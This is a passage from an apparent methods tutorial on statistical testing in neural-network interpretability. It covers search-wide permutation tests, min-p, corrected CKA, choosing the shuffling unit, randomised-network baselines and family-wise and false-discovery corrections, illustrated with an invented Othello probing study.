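Min-p is useful even with balanced accuracy, because chance scores still spread more widely for an encoding with a rare class. In the earlier example with 100 positions, the standard deviation was 5 points for the 50:50 split and 8.3 points for the 10:90 split. With one uninformative probe for each split and independent scores, the max-statistic threshold at the 5% level is about 64% for both. The min-p thresholds are about 60% for the 50:50 split and 66% for the 10:90 split. Under the max-statistic method, nearly all false positives therefore come from the 10:90 split, and a probe on the 50:50 split needs an unnecessarily high score to reach significance.

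Min-p needs only one round of shuffling to get both the p-values and the distribution of their minimum, as *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) explains. The team stores every score from every shuffle, not just the best. For each probe, it ranks the real score and the 999 shuffled scores together from best to worst and divides each rank by 1,000 to get a p-value. It then takes the smallest p-value in each shuffle and compares the smallest real p-value with these minimums. The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, hardly any other cut-off shared by all tests could detect more true effects once the number of tests is large.

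Ranks are coarse, though, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes as a drawback of using minimum p-values. In the invented study, each of the 720 probes has one shuffle out of 1,000 in which it gets its top rank, and so its smallest possible p-value, 0.001. If the probes are independent, about 51% of the shuffles contain at least one such top rank. Even a probe whose real score beats all 999 of its shuffled scores would then get a corrected p-value of about 0.51.

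The remedy is to take the maximum first wherever the scores are comparable. Within one encoding, all 120 probes have the same labels and the same chance level, so the team can take the highest of the 120 scores for each encoding, convert those six maxima to p-values, and take the smallest. The lowest corrected p-value it can then get is about 0.006. In the invented study, all six encodings split the positions 100 to 100, so min-p and the plain maximum should give similar answers. In a search with unequal classes, the choice between them can change the result.

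### How the method does on pure noise

Mandl and colleagues tested min-p on records of 3,163 neurosurgical operations. The question was whether a patient's blood oxygen level during surgery affects later complications. Researchers could reasonably answer it in 48 ways, combining two treatments of missing data, two models for filling in unmeasured oxygen levels, default or tuned settings for those models, the mean or median level per patient, and three ways of testing the link.

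To simulate data with no real links, they kept the oxygen levels and replaced the complications with coin tosses, 1,000 times for each of six sample sizes. At least one of the 48 analyses gave p < 0.05 in about 70% of the datasets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000. Those rates match what 24 to 28 independent tests would produce, roughly half the number of analyses. With min-p, the false positive rate was 5% at every sample size. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, gave a rate below 5% and found fewer links in the real data than min-p did. In the invented study, Bonferroni raises the p-value from 0.0004 to 0.30, while the search-wide test gives 0.062.

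Mandl and colleagues leave open whether such a test detects more real effects than choosing on one half of the data and testing on the other. In the invented study, suppose one of the 720 probes has a true accuracy of 65%, the rest have learned nothing, and the scores are independent. Comparing the best score on all 200 positions with the threshold for the highest of 720 scores gives p < 0.05 about 66% of the time. Choosing a probe on 100 positions and testing it on the other 100 does so only about 44% of the time, mainly because the first step chooses the right probe less than half the time. However, testing the best score on all 200 positions gives no unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy.

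The closest published work to a search-wide test for neural networks is on representational similarity, which compares the activations of two networks on the same inputs, without probes or labels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines the common practice of comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting the highest similarity.

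Their main measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per activation, and subtract from each column its mean. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. It is 1 when one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and high when pairs of inputs that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. Two unrelated networks would ideally score 0, but with few inputs and many activations they score well above it.

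Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial networks whose activations were all independent random numbers, with eight times as many activations per layer as inputs. They varied the depth from 2 to 128 layers, giving 4 to 16,384 pairs of layers. The highest CKA rose with depth although the networks were unrelated. Correcting each pair of layers separately didn't solve the problem. That correction shuffles the inputs, finds the score that 5% of shuffles exceed, sets scores at or below it to zero and rescales the rest. Each unrelated pair still has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold. If the pairs were independent and each had a 5% chance, at least one of 4 would exceed its threshold 19% of the time, and at least one of 16,384 practically always.

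What worked was to apply one shuffle of the inputs to all layers of one network, recompute the whole table of similarities, and record its maximum. The threshold τ is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed, and the corrected score is

(highest similarity − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the highest similarity is below τ. This score stayed the same at every depth. Gröger and colleagues prove that the resulting p-value is valid for any summary of the table, such as the average of the ten highest entries, as long as the shuffles use the same summary. By the same rule, the team's 62% would get a corrected score of zero, because with p = 0.062 it does not pass the 5% threshold.

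The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when one handles images and the other text. Gröger and colleagues then returned to real networks and compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the highest linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before correction to 0.45 after. For a measure based only on whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

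The fall from 0.86 to 0.45 reflects more than the search over layers. More capable models also tend to have more activations per layer, which raises CKA between unrelated networks, and the correction removes both effects. A version of CKA designed to avoid the second effect started at 0.65 and fell to −0.01, which suggests that the search over layers accounts for a good part of the trend. All 204 pairs remained significantly similar after correction, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. The similarity is therefore real, but the correction removed much of the evidence that it grows with capability.

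Comparisons of probes across models of different depth have the same problem. Acharya and colleagues avoided it by probing 12 layers in every model. A search-wide test for each model also accounts for the size of the search, and it lets researchers probe every layer.

### What repeating the search costs

With 999 shuffles, the invented team has to fit 720 × 1,000 = 720,000 probes, or 18 million if the search function includes the nested cross-validation described earlier. Nearly all of this work is unnecessary for one kind of linear probe.

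Ridge regression trains a probe by minimising the squared error plus a penalty λ on the squared weights. For a yes/no target, the labels are +1 and −1. If X holds the training activations, *y* the training labels and Z the held-out activations, the held-out predictions are

ŷ = Z(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ*y*

where I is the identity matrix. Everything to the left of *y* is a matrix that contains no labels. The team computes it once and multiplies it by each new set of labels. The result is exactly what refitting the probe would give.

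Braun (2026) uses this shortcut in *Excess Separability* to look for signs that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. With *n* examples, *d* activations and *K* cross-validation folds, building the matrix takes on the order of K(nd² + d³) operations, and each shuffle takes about n². For 2,000 examples and 2,048 activations, Braun measured 6.51 seconds to build the matrix and 1.19 milliseconds per shuffle, or 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. Refitting the probe for every shuffle would take an estimated 1.9 hours.

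In the invented search, the matrix depends on the layer and the penalty but not on the encoding, so 24 layers and five penalties require 120 matrices. A seventh encoding would add only one more set of labels to multiply. At Braun's speeds, computing the 120 matrices takes about 13 minutes and the 720,000 multiplications take about 14 minutes, compared with roughly four weeks to refit every probe.

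The shortcut fails if any other step depends on the labels. A team that picks the penalty by cross-validation inside the training data, for example, has to repeat that choice for every shuffle, although each attempt is still just a multiplication. Logistic regression has no such shortcut because its predictions are not a fixed matrix times the labels, so researchers have to refit it for every shuffle. A team that wants to use the shortcut has to use ridge regression for both the real data and the shuffles, because scoring the real data with a logistic probe would make the two searches differ. Braun expects ridge and logistic regression to rank layers similarly but lists this as something still to check.

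The invented team trained its probes on some games and used the 200 held-out positions only for scoring, so it has an option that needs even less compute. It can keep the 720 trained probes, shuffle the states of the 200 positions, rebuild the labels and rescore the stored predictions. This takes seconds for any kind of probe, and it is valid because the probes were fixed before the team used those positions. The test then applies only to the probes the team trained.

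Cross-validation rules out keeping the probes fixed, since each example's label also helps to train the probes for the other folds. In Braun's simulations, resampling the scored examples with the cross-validated probes held fixed gave false positives in 3% to 9% of datasets, depending on the set-up. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probes gave false positives in 2% to 2.5%. The nominal rate was 5%.

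When refitting is unavoidable, a team can still use fewer shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200, having found that thresholds settle after about 50. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2016) compares several other ways to reduce the computation. One, based on the negative binomial distribution, stops as soon as a set number of shuffled bests, say ten, have matched or exceeded the real one. If the true p-value is 0.26, that takes about 38 shuffles instead of 999, which is enough to show that the result isn't significant. Another fits a smooth curve to the upper tail of a few hundred shuffled results. This allows p-values below 1/(B + 1), the usual minimum with B shuffles, but relies on the curve having the right shape.

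### What the rerun leaves out

A permutation test corrects only for the steps that the function repeats on each shuffle, so the function should re-estimate any number that comes from the data. Braun found an example of this problem in the protocol that *Excess Separability* proposes. The protocol subtracts a baseline from the probe's accuracy at each layer, to remove differences between the two sets of questions that have nothing to do with training. The baseline is estimated from random splits of the data, but the permutation test kept it fixed. When Braun recomputed it with different splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results did. The paper's only significant finding had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for this variation.

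Unrecorded attempts cause more trouble. Suppose the invented team had actually tried 24 definitions of "ahead", dropped 18 that looked unpromising on the same 200 positions, and reported only the other six. The permutation test on those six would still give a p-value of 0.062. If the 18 dropped definitions behave like three more independent sets of six, the probability that at least one of the 24 reaches 62% by chance is 1 − 0.938⁴, or about 0.23. Readers of the paper cannot detect this, and the team can correct it later only if it remembers the 18 definitions well enough to rerun them.

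A search with several rounds can go into the function if the team can state the rule it followed. If the rule was "keep the three best layers, then try four new encodings there", the function has to repeat both rounds on each shuffle. If the team instead looked at plots and had an idea, that step can't be programmed. The team can then put into the function every option it tried or might plausibly have tried. If the list is complete, the best score on each shuffle is at least as high as the actual search would have found, so the p-value is conservative. However, real effects then have to clear a higher threshold.

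A team that logs every fit from the first day, including the failures, avoids most of these problems. Mandl and colleagues also mention preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they run it, but they note that this is hard for exploratory questions. Ideas that came from insight instead of a list can only be tested on fresh data. For example, a permutation test can't repeat on shuffled data the observation that led Nanda to the mine/yours encoding, but a probe trained with the new labels could be tested on games that played no part in the idea.

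### Running every defensible choice

The permutation tests described so far assume that researchers will report their best result. Specification-curve analysis, introduced in *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), drops that assumption. Researchers list all the analyses that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant. They run them all, plot the results in order of size, mark which choices produced each one, and test the whole set jointly. *Specification Curve* applies the method to three published findings, on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and on the effect of giving hurricanes female names. One proved robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

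The joint test also uses shuffled data, but it can summarize the results differently, such as by the median effect over all analyses. Mandl and colleagues argue against the median with a hypothetical example in which 99 of 100 analyses are unsuitable and show no effect, while one is suitable and shows a strong, real effect. The median effect is zero, so the test misses the real effect, but a test based on the smallest p-value would detect it.

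Searches over target encodings often resemble that case. If a network encodes only which player is to move and who has more discs from that player's point of view, probes for the five other definitions may all be near chance, which would put the median of the 720 near chance too. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), Del Giudice and Gangestad raise a related concern about what it means to call alternatives arbitrary when one of them may be better justified than the others. Each definition of "ahead" is a different claim about the network, so there is no reason to expect two of them to both hold. But a result that depends on the penalty strength is suspect, because the claim being tested is the same.

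A single function can treat these two kinds of choice differently. For each encoding, the team takes the median accuracy over the five penalties and a band of layers fixed in advance, then keeps the encoding with the highest median. It repeats all of this on every shuffle. The score then no longer depends on one lucky combination of layer and penalty, and the shuffles have to correct only for a choice among six encodings. The median can miss a variable that the network encodes at only two or three layers, so the band should be narrow if there is reason to expect that.

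## What to shuffle: examples, groups or the network

The invented team got its search-wide p-value of 0.062 from shuffles in which any of the 200 positions could swap boards with any other. But the positions come from only 40 games, five from each, and positions from the same game resemble one another. Shuffling positions individually makes the test too lenient, and the error grows with the number of probes in the search.

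### Exchangeability and the shuffling unit

A permutation test compares the real data with rearranged copies. The comparison is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every rearrangement is as likely as the real data. Data with this property are called exchangeable, but they are not necessarily independent. For example, hands dealt from one pack of cards depend on each other, because no card can be in two hands, but swapping two players' hands gives an equally likely deal.

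Single positions from several games are not exchangeable, because nearby positions in the same game tend to have the same label and similar activations. If black has more discs at move 30, black often has more at move 32 too, and the network's input is almost the same at both moves. Shuffling single positions makes the five labels within a game unrelated to one another, unlike the labels in real games.

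Suppose an uninformative probe happens to answer "black" for all five positions of a game that black leads throughout. It gets five right answers from one lucky guess, whereas it would need five lucky guesses if the labels were shuffled across individual positions. Chance scores therefore vary more on the real data than on the shuffled data, and the real score beats the shuffled ones too often.

The remedy is to shuffle whole games, assigning all five boards from one game, in order, to the activations of another. Prompts about one entity also need to be shuffled as a group. If 40 countries each appear in five prompts and the target is whether the country is in Africa, the dataset has 40 independent labels, not 200, so all five prompts about Kenya must get the same shuffled label.

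Whole games can swap boards only if they contribute the same number of positions. The team should also sample the same move numbers in every game, or swap boards only between games sampled at the same move numbers. Each board then keeps its move number and player to move, so the shuffled searches include whatever a probe can achieve from those two facts alone. That can be a lot, since the Othello baseline that used only the square and the move number was right 61.8% of the time. If a swap changes the move number, a low p-value may mean only that the activations contain the move number.

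### What 200 positions are worth

Take an uninformative probe, and let *v* be the variance of its being right or wrong on one position. Let *r* be the correlation between being right on two positions of the same game. The number of right answers among the *m* positions of a game then has variance

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The first term is the sum of the variances of the positions, and the second is the sum of the covariances of all the pairs. If the positions were independent, only the first term, *mv*, would remain. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by it gives the number of independent examples that would have the same spread.

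With five positions per game and a within-game correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 positions are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. The standard deviation of an uninformative probe's accuracy rises from 3.5 percentage points to 6.1. The team's 62% is then about two standard deviations above chance instead of 3.4, and the p-value for a single probe fixed in advance rises from 0.0004 to about 0.025.

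A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. For an uninformative probe with balanced classes, *r* is the correlation between its predictions at the two positions multiplied by the correlation between the labels, so two correlations of 0.7 give an *r* of about 0.5. Because *r* depends on the labels, the design effect differs between encodings and tends to be larger for those whose label seldom changes during a game.

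Sampling more positions from the same games soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.5, *m* positions from one game are worth 2*m*/(*m* + 1) independent positions. This is always less than two, so the 40 games are worth fewer than 80 independent positions, however many are sampled.

Shuffling the wrong unit distorts results much more when many probes are tried. For one probe, shuffling single positions raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 17%. For 720 independent probes, the same shuffling would put the 5% threshold at 128 right answers, or 64%. With the wider spread, each uninformative probe has about a 1.2% chance of reaching 128, so at least one of the 720 almost always would. The best would score about 69% on average, rather than the 61% expected from shuffling single positions. If the team's overlapping probes behave like 150 independent ones, as its p-value of 0.062 implied,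 about 98% of the game-level shuffles would match or beat 62%.

### Splitting and shuffling by the same unit

The training and test sets should be split by the same unit that is shuffled. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) measured what happens when the two units differ, in a search for a difference in activations between questions that test knowledge and questions that test reasoning. The data were 100 questions from each of 16 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each subject has one label, so there are 16 labels to shuffle, not 1,600.

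As a control, they split the subjects alphabetically into two halves, an arbitrary division that should mean nothing. They trained a probe on the OLMo 3 7B model with questions from all 16 subjects and tested it on other questions from the same subjects. Its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two classes, was 0.802, where chance is about 0.5. None of 9,999 shuffles of the labels across individual questions reached that score, which gave a p-value of 0.0001. When they held out whole subjects and shuffled the labels by subject, the score was 0.574 and the p-value 0.228.

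The 0.802 score would probably recur on new questions from the same subjects, so it is not luck. A probe can learn to identify a question's subject and which half that subject belongs to, however the subjects are divided. Shuffling labels question by question hides this problem, because each subject then has questions with both labels and the subject no longer predicts the label. Shuffling labels by subject would have exposed it even with the leaky split, because probes trained on the shuffled labels would also have scored about 0.8.

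With the real labels, the probes scored 0.78 to 0.81 on held-out subjects in five models, and every p-value was 0.0042 or lower. The test used all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of the 16 subjects and repeated the search for the best place in the network each time. So luck, the search and shared subjects do not explain the result. But a comparable probe given only the text of the prompts scored 0.755, and the activations' advantage of 0.017 to 0.070 was not significant in any model.

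Using the correct unit leaves few independent observations, so real effects become hard to detect. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad planted an artificial difference between two arbitrary groups of subjects and tested for it with a probe that corrected for the wording of the prompts. The test missed the difference in all ten attempts when the difference was 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and in five of ten when it was 4.

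### Twelve pairs in a search over layers

The same issue arises in experiments that alter a network instead of probing it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether the language model Mistral-7B uses its representation of a person's demographic identity when it predicts survey answers. The study used activation patching, which here means giving the model a prompt that states a respondent's identity and replacing the activations for that identity at one layer with those for another. It then measured whether the predicted answers moved towards the second group's actual answers.

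Robbani did this at each of the 32 layers for six combinations of attributes, such as race with political ideology. Each combination had 240 items, with 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups. For each item, Robbani compared the shift from patching a layer with the shift from patching a random layer. If the layer has no special role, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the permutation test randomly flips the signs of the differences instead of shuffling labels. It applies the same flips to all layers and records the highest *t* over the 32, where *t* is the average difference divided by its standard error.

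The 20 questions about one pair share the same two identities, so their signs have to flip together. Twelve pairs allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of signs, and Robbani computed them all. The table gives the p-value of the best layer for each shuffling unit.

| Attributes | Flipping 240 items separately | Flipping 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and political ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
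| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 |

Four of the six combinations look significant when the items are flipped separately, and none does when the pairs are flipped. Even weakly related questions can cause this difference. For race and political ideology, layer 11 was best by both methods, with a *t* of 4.55 over items and 3.22 over pairs. The squared ratio of these values gives a design effect of about 2. With 20 questions per pair, that corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05 between a pair's questions.

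One result held up, for race and political ideology at layer 11, which Robbani had chosen from a separate analysis before running the sweep. At that layer alone, the pair-level p-value was 0.0020. Accounting for the search over 32 layers raised it to 0.066, roughly 32 times as much. With only 12 independent units, a layer fixed in advance can be significant when the best layer of a search is not. Robbani concludes that follow-up work needs more pairs rather than more questions.

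### Too few conditions to shuffle

Some variables have so few distinct values that a permutation test can hardly reach significance. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week on a circle. Its 49 prompts combine seven starting days with seven intervals and ask which day comes that many days later.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict where each day of the week falls on a circle in calendar order, and wants to know whether another order would fit as well. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven places. But a linear probe fits a circle equally well after someone rotates or mirrors it, so the assignments come in sets of 14 with the same score. That leaves 5,040/14 = 360 distinct orders, including the real one. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/360, or about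 0.0028, however many prompts the researcher uses.

*Random Triangles and Polygons in the Plane* (2017) applies the same count to the four sides of a quadrilateral. The sides' 24 possible orders give only three different shapes. A test that shuffles the season labels to check whether a network arranges the four seasons in a circle therefore can't produce a p-value below 1/3. For *n* conditions, the number of distinct circular orders is (*n* − 1)!/2.

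| Conditions on a circle | Distinct orders | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 360 | 0.0028 |
| 12 | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 |

A Bonferroni correction for searching the 32 layers of Mistral 7B raises the lowest possible p-value for weekdays from 1/360 to 32/360, or 0.089, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level. A search-wide permutation test, which applies each reordering of the weekdays to all layers at once and records the best score, can still reach 1/360.

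Shuffling the 49 prompts separately doesn't avoid the limit. It produces far more arrangements and tiny p-values, but it tests the null hypothesis that the activations have nothing to do with the day. That hypothesis is false for any network that distinguishes the word "Monday" from "Tuesday", whatever order it puts the days in.

In other studies, separate shuffles are the correct choice. *ParaGeo* (2026), a study of variation in how people say things, tested whether 80 classes have the same characteristic features in every sentence. Each shuffle reassigned the labels independently within each sentence. The paper notes that one shuffle shared by all sentences would only rename the classes. Accuracy was 9.5% with the real labels and averaged 1.2% with shuffled labels.

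More prompts also don't add more days. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) points out that holding out one day leaves only six examples for fitting the probe. With six points and thousands of activations, a linear probe can fit any order perfectly. Times of day, as in "Monday evening", don't seem to provide intermediate points. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), adding a time of day moved the activations only slightly around the weekday circle, by about as much as additions unrelated to time.

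Targets with two classes have a similar limit. A probe scores the same if the two classes swap names, so each way of dividing the groups between the classes counts twice. With eight subjects in each class, the lowest possible p-value is 2/12,870, or 0.00016. With five in each it is 2/252, or 0.0079, and with three in each it is 0.1. If a dataset has three groups and each has its own label, there are only six ways to shuffle the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or 0.167, however many observations each group contains.

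A researcher with too few conditions can choose a variable with more of them, such as months instead of seasons, or test several variables jointly. Three separate cycles of four items have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combined orders, which allows a p-value as low as 0.037, but the result supports only a claim about the three cycles together.

### Different nulls for different claims

Shuffling the labels tests whether a score could be due to luck. It does not test whether the probe learned the task from its training labels or whether the network's training contributed to the result. Those two explanations each need a separate null.

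| Null | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled by group | Which activations go with which labels | Luck, including the luck of a search |
| One random label per word | The labels, though every use of a word keeps the same one | The probe memorises individual words |
| Randomised network | The trained weights | The input and the network's design already suffice |

A 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word a random label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the paper, uses the example of part-of-speech tagging, where a probe must assign one of 45 tags, such as "noun", to each word in a text. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. No network can have learned these tags in advance, so a probe can get them right only by recognising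 the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Selectivity changed the interpretation of some earlier results. In ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, tagging accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second, but selectivity was 5.4 points lower. The first layer is closer to the input, so its advantage may come from making words easier to identify. A small neural network probe scored 97.1% on a random baseline representation and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 10.8 points higher for ELMo, although accuracy alone suggested that its training added nothing.

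A control task is close to a single shuffle that treats each word as a unit. A researcher could turn it into a search-wide test by drawing many sets of random tags, repeating the search on each and recording the best score. However, related words tend to have similar activations, so real tags would almost always beat random ones, even in a network that encodes little grammar. The size of the gap between their scores is therefore more informative than its p-value.

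Researchers still use control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained control probes alongside part-of-speech probes. When the probes had less training data, the peak of one of its measures rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its full-data value. After the paper subtracted the same measure for the control task, the peak stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its full-data value.

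Claims about geometry may need a different null. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffled labels to test whether a classifier could separate two sets of conditions. It also measured whether a classifier trained on some conditions works on others, which requires the conditions to share a direction in the activations. For that measure, it shuffled the activation dimensions separately within each of eight conditions, which keeps the values in each condition but destroys any shared direction. This null is a useful reference point but not an exact test, because the dimensions of a real network are not interchangeable.

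### Randomised networks

Researchers can test what training contributes by comparing the trained network with copies of the same design that have random weights. Li and colleagues did this with one untrained network when they probed Othello-GPT. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test by randomising the network *B* times and running the same analysis on each copy. It calculates the p-value with the formula used for shuffled labels, counting the trained network as one of the *B* + 1 networks. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with *B* = 100.

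The first task was to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from IMDb reviews. A linear probe on each layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. But no layer scored significantly better than the same layer in the randomised copies, which still pass on some information about the words, though the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers beat the randomised copies. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network first uses to represent its tokens, and it survives passing through random layers.

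The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The probes were ridge regressions, scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that they explain. For this task, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network scored higher than the randomised copies, and in its final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among those copies.

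Randomising the whole network measures the effect of all the training, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest isolates what the later layers add. For the place names, a probe can score 0.45 before the network's layers have processed the input, so comparing that score with zero overstates the evidence for a map of the world inside the network. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. Rotations suit claims about individual neurons, but they are no use for a linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights, because its score stays exactly the same after a rotation.

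All three experiments test each layer separately. BERT has 12 layers, so if the layers were independent and training made no difference, at least one would pass at the 5% level 46% of the time. This does not affect the sentiment result, where no layer passed, but a claim based on the best layer needs a correction. The team should run the whole search on every randomised network, keep each network's best score, and compare the trained network's best score with those.

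Raw scores are a poor basis for that maximum, because the baseline differs between layers. In the place-name experiment, every randomised copy has the same embeddings as the trained network and therefore scores at least 0.45 somewhere. A real gain in a late layer, where the copies score 0.38, could go unnoticed. It is better to standardise first:

1. For each combination of encoding, layer and penalty, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all *B* + 1 networks, including the trained one.
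2. Express every network's score as a number of standard deviations above that mean, leaving out any combination on which all networks score the same.
3. Take the highest standardised score for each network, and calculate the p-value from the rank of the trained network.

Randomising the network takes longer than shuffling labels, because each randomised network produces new activations and the ridge shortcut's calculations have to be redone. The invented search's 120 matrices take 13 minutes for one network and about 22 hours for 100. Twenty networks take a little over four hours and can still give a p-value as low as 0.048. However, all the networks process the same 40 games, so the comparison can't show whether the result would recur on other games.

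## Controlling errors when several encodings are reported

A low p-value from a search-wide permutation test supports only the claim that a probe can decode at least one of the encodings tried. Papers often claim more, for example that a network encodes both "the player to move has more discs" and "the player to move has more legal moves", when either claim could be false while the other is true.

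One shortcut is to run the search-wide test first. If it is significant, the team declares an encoding significant whenever its own p-value is below 0.05. Suppose one of the six encodings is easy to decode and the other five are unrelated to the activations and to each other. The easy encoding will almost always make the search-wide test significant. The probability that at least one of the other five then has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

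The gate limits false positives only when all six encodings are uninformative. Lecture slides from Bioconductor, a software project for genetics, call this weak control, which limits the error rate when every null hypothesis is true. Strong control limits the error rate whichever null hypotheses are true. A team that names particular encodings as informative needs strong control.

### One p-value per encoding

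A family is the set of tests over which a researcher controls an error rate. The team wants to make claims about six encodings, and the layer and the penalty are only means of testing them. A family of six tests therefore fits its claims better than a family of 720, with one test for each probe.

As in the min-p test, the team gets one p-value per encoding by ranking the best of its 120 probes against the best probe from each shuffle. That p-value already accounts for the choice among 24 layers and five penalties, so the team only needs to correct for testing six encodings.

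*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) states that "families group tests by their claims, not by convenience." Its 16 main results, from two backends, two models and four datasets, form one family. Another 24 tests, which check how robust one of the main claims is, form a second family.

Splitting tests into families weakens the overall guarantee. With four families, each controlled at 5%, the probability of a false positive somewhere in the paper can reach 20%. A team that made each of its six encodings a separate family would be applying no correction. The team therefore has to define the family before seeing the results and include any encodings it later drops.

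### Four corrections on the same six p-values

Suppose the team repeats its study on many new games and shuffles whole games 999 times. The six encodings combine three measures of being ahead (discs, legal moves and edge squares) with two viewpoints (black and the player to move). The table lists invented p-values from smallest to largest, with the threshold each must not exceed under each of four corrections at the 0.05 level.

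| Encoding | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move, discs | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| Player to move, legal moves | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| Player to move, edge squares | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| Black, legal moves | 0.03 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
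| Black, edge squares | 0.04 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| Black, discs | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| Encodings declared decodable | | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false positive among the six tests. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here 0.0083. If *m*₀ of the *m* null hypotheses are true, the probability that at least one of their p-values is that low is at most *m*₀ × 0.05/*m*, which never exceeds 0.05.

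Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example, the fourth p-value, 0.03, exceeds 0.05/3, so only the first three encodings are significant. Any encoding that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm.

Holm's larger thresholds still control the FWER. When the procedure reaches its first true null hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones, of which there are only *m* − *m*₀. At least *m*₀ tests therefore remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*₀. A false positive requires at least one of the *m*₀ true nulls to have a p-value that low, which has a probability of at most 5% however the tests depend on one another.

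Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the encodings declared decodable. The share counts as zero when a team declares none. A team that tests *m* encodings and accepts every p-value up to a cut-off *t* can expect at most *mt* false positives, so if *R* encodings pass, *mt*/*R* is a cautious estimate of the false share. The procedure accepts as many encodings as it can while keeping this estimate at or below 0.05. At a cut-off of 0.04, five of the six encodings pass and the estimate is 6 × 0.04/5 = 0.048. Unlike Holm, the procedure works from the largest p-value down, so an encoding can miss its own threshold and still pass if one with a larger p-value meets its threshold.

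The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Benjamini-Yekutieli removes that condition by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.45 for six tests and about 7.2 for 720. It is a poor choice here because Holm is also valid under any dependence, controls the FDR by controlling the FWER, and finds three encodings significant where Benjamini-Yekutieli finds one.

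Papers often report adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula for Benjamini-Hochberg. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the adjusted value in position *i* is

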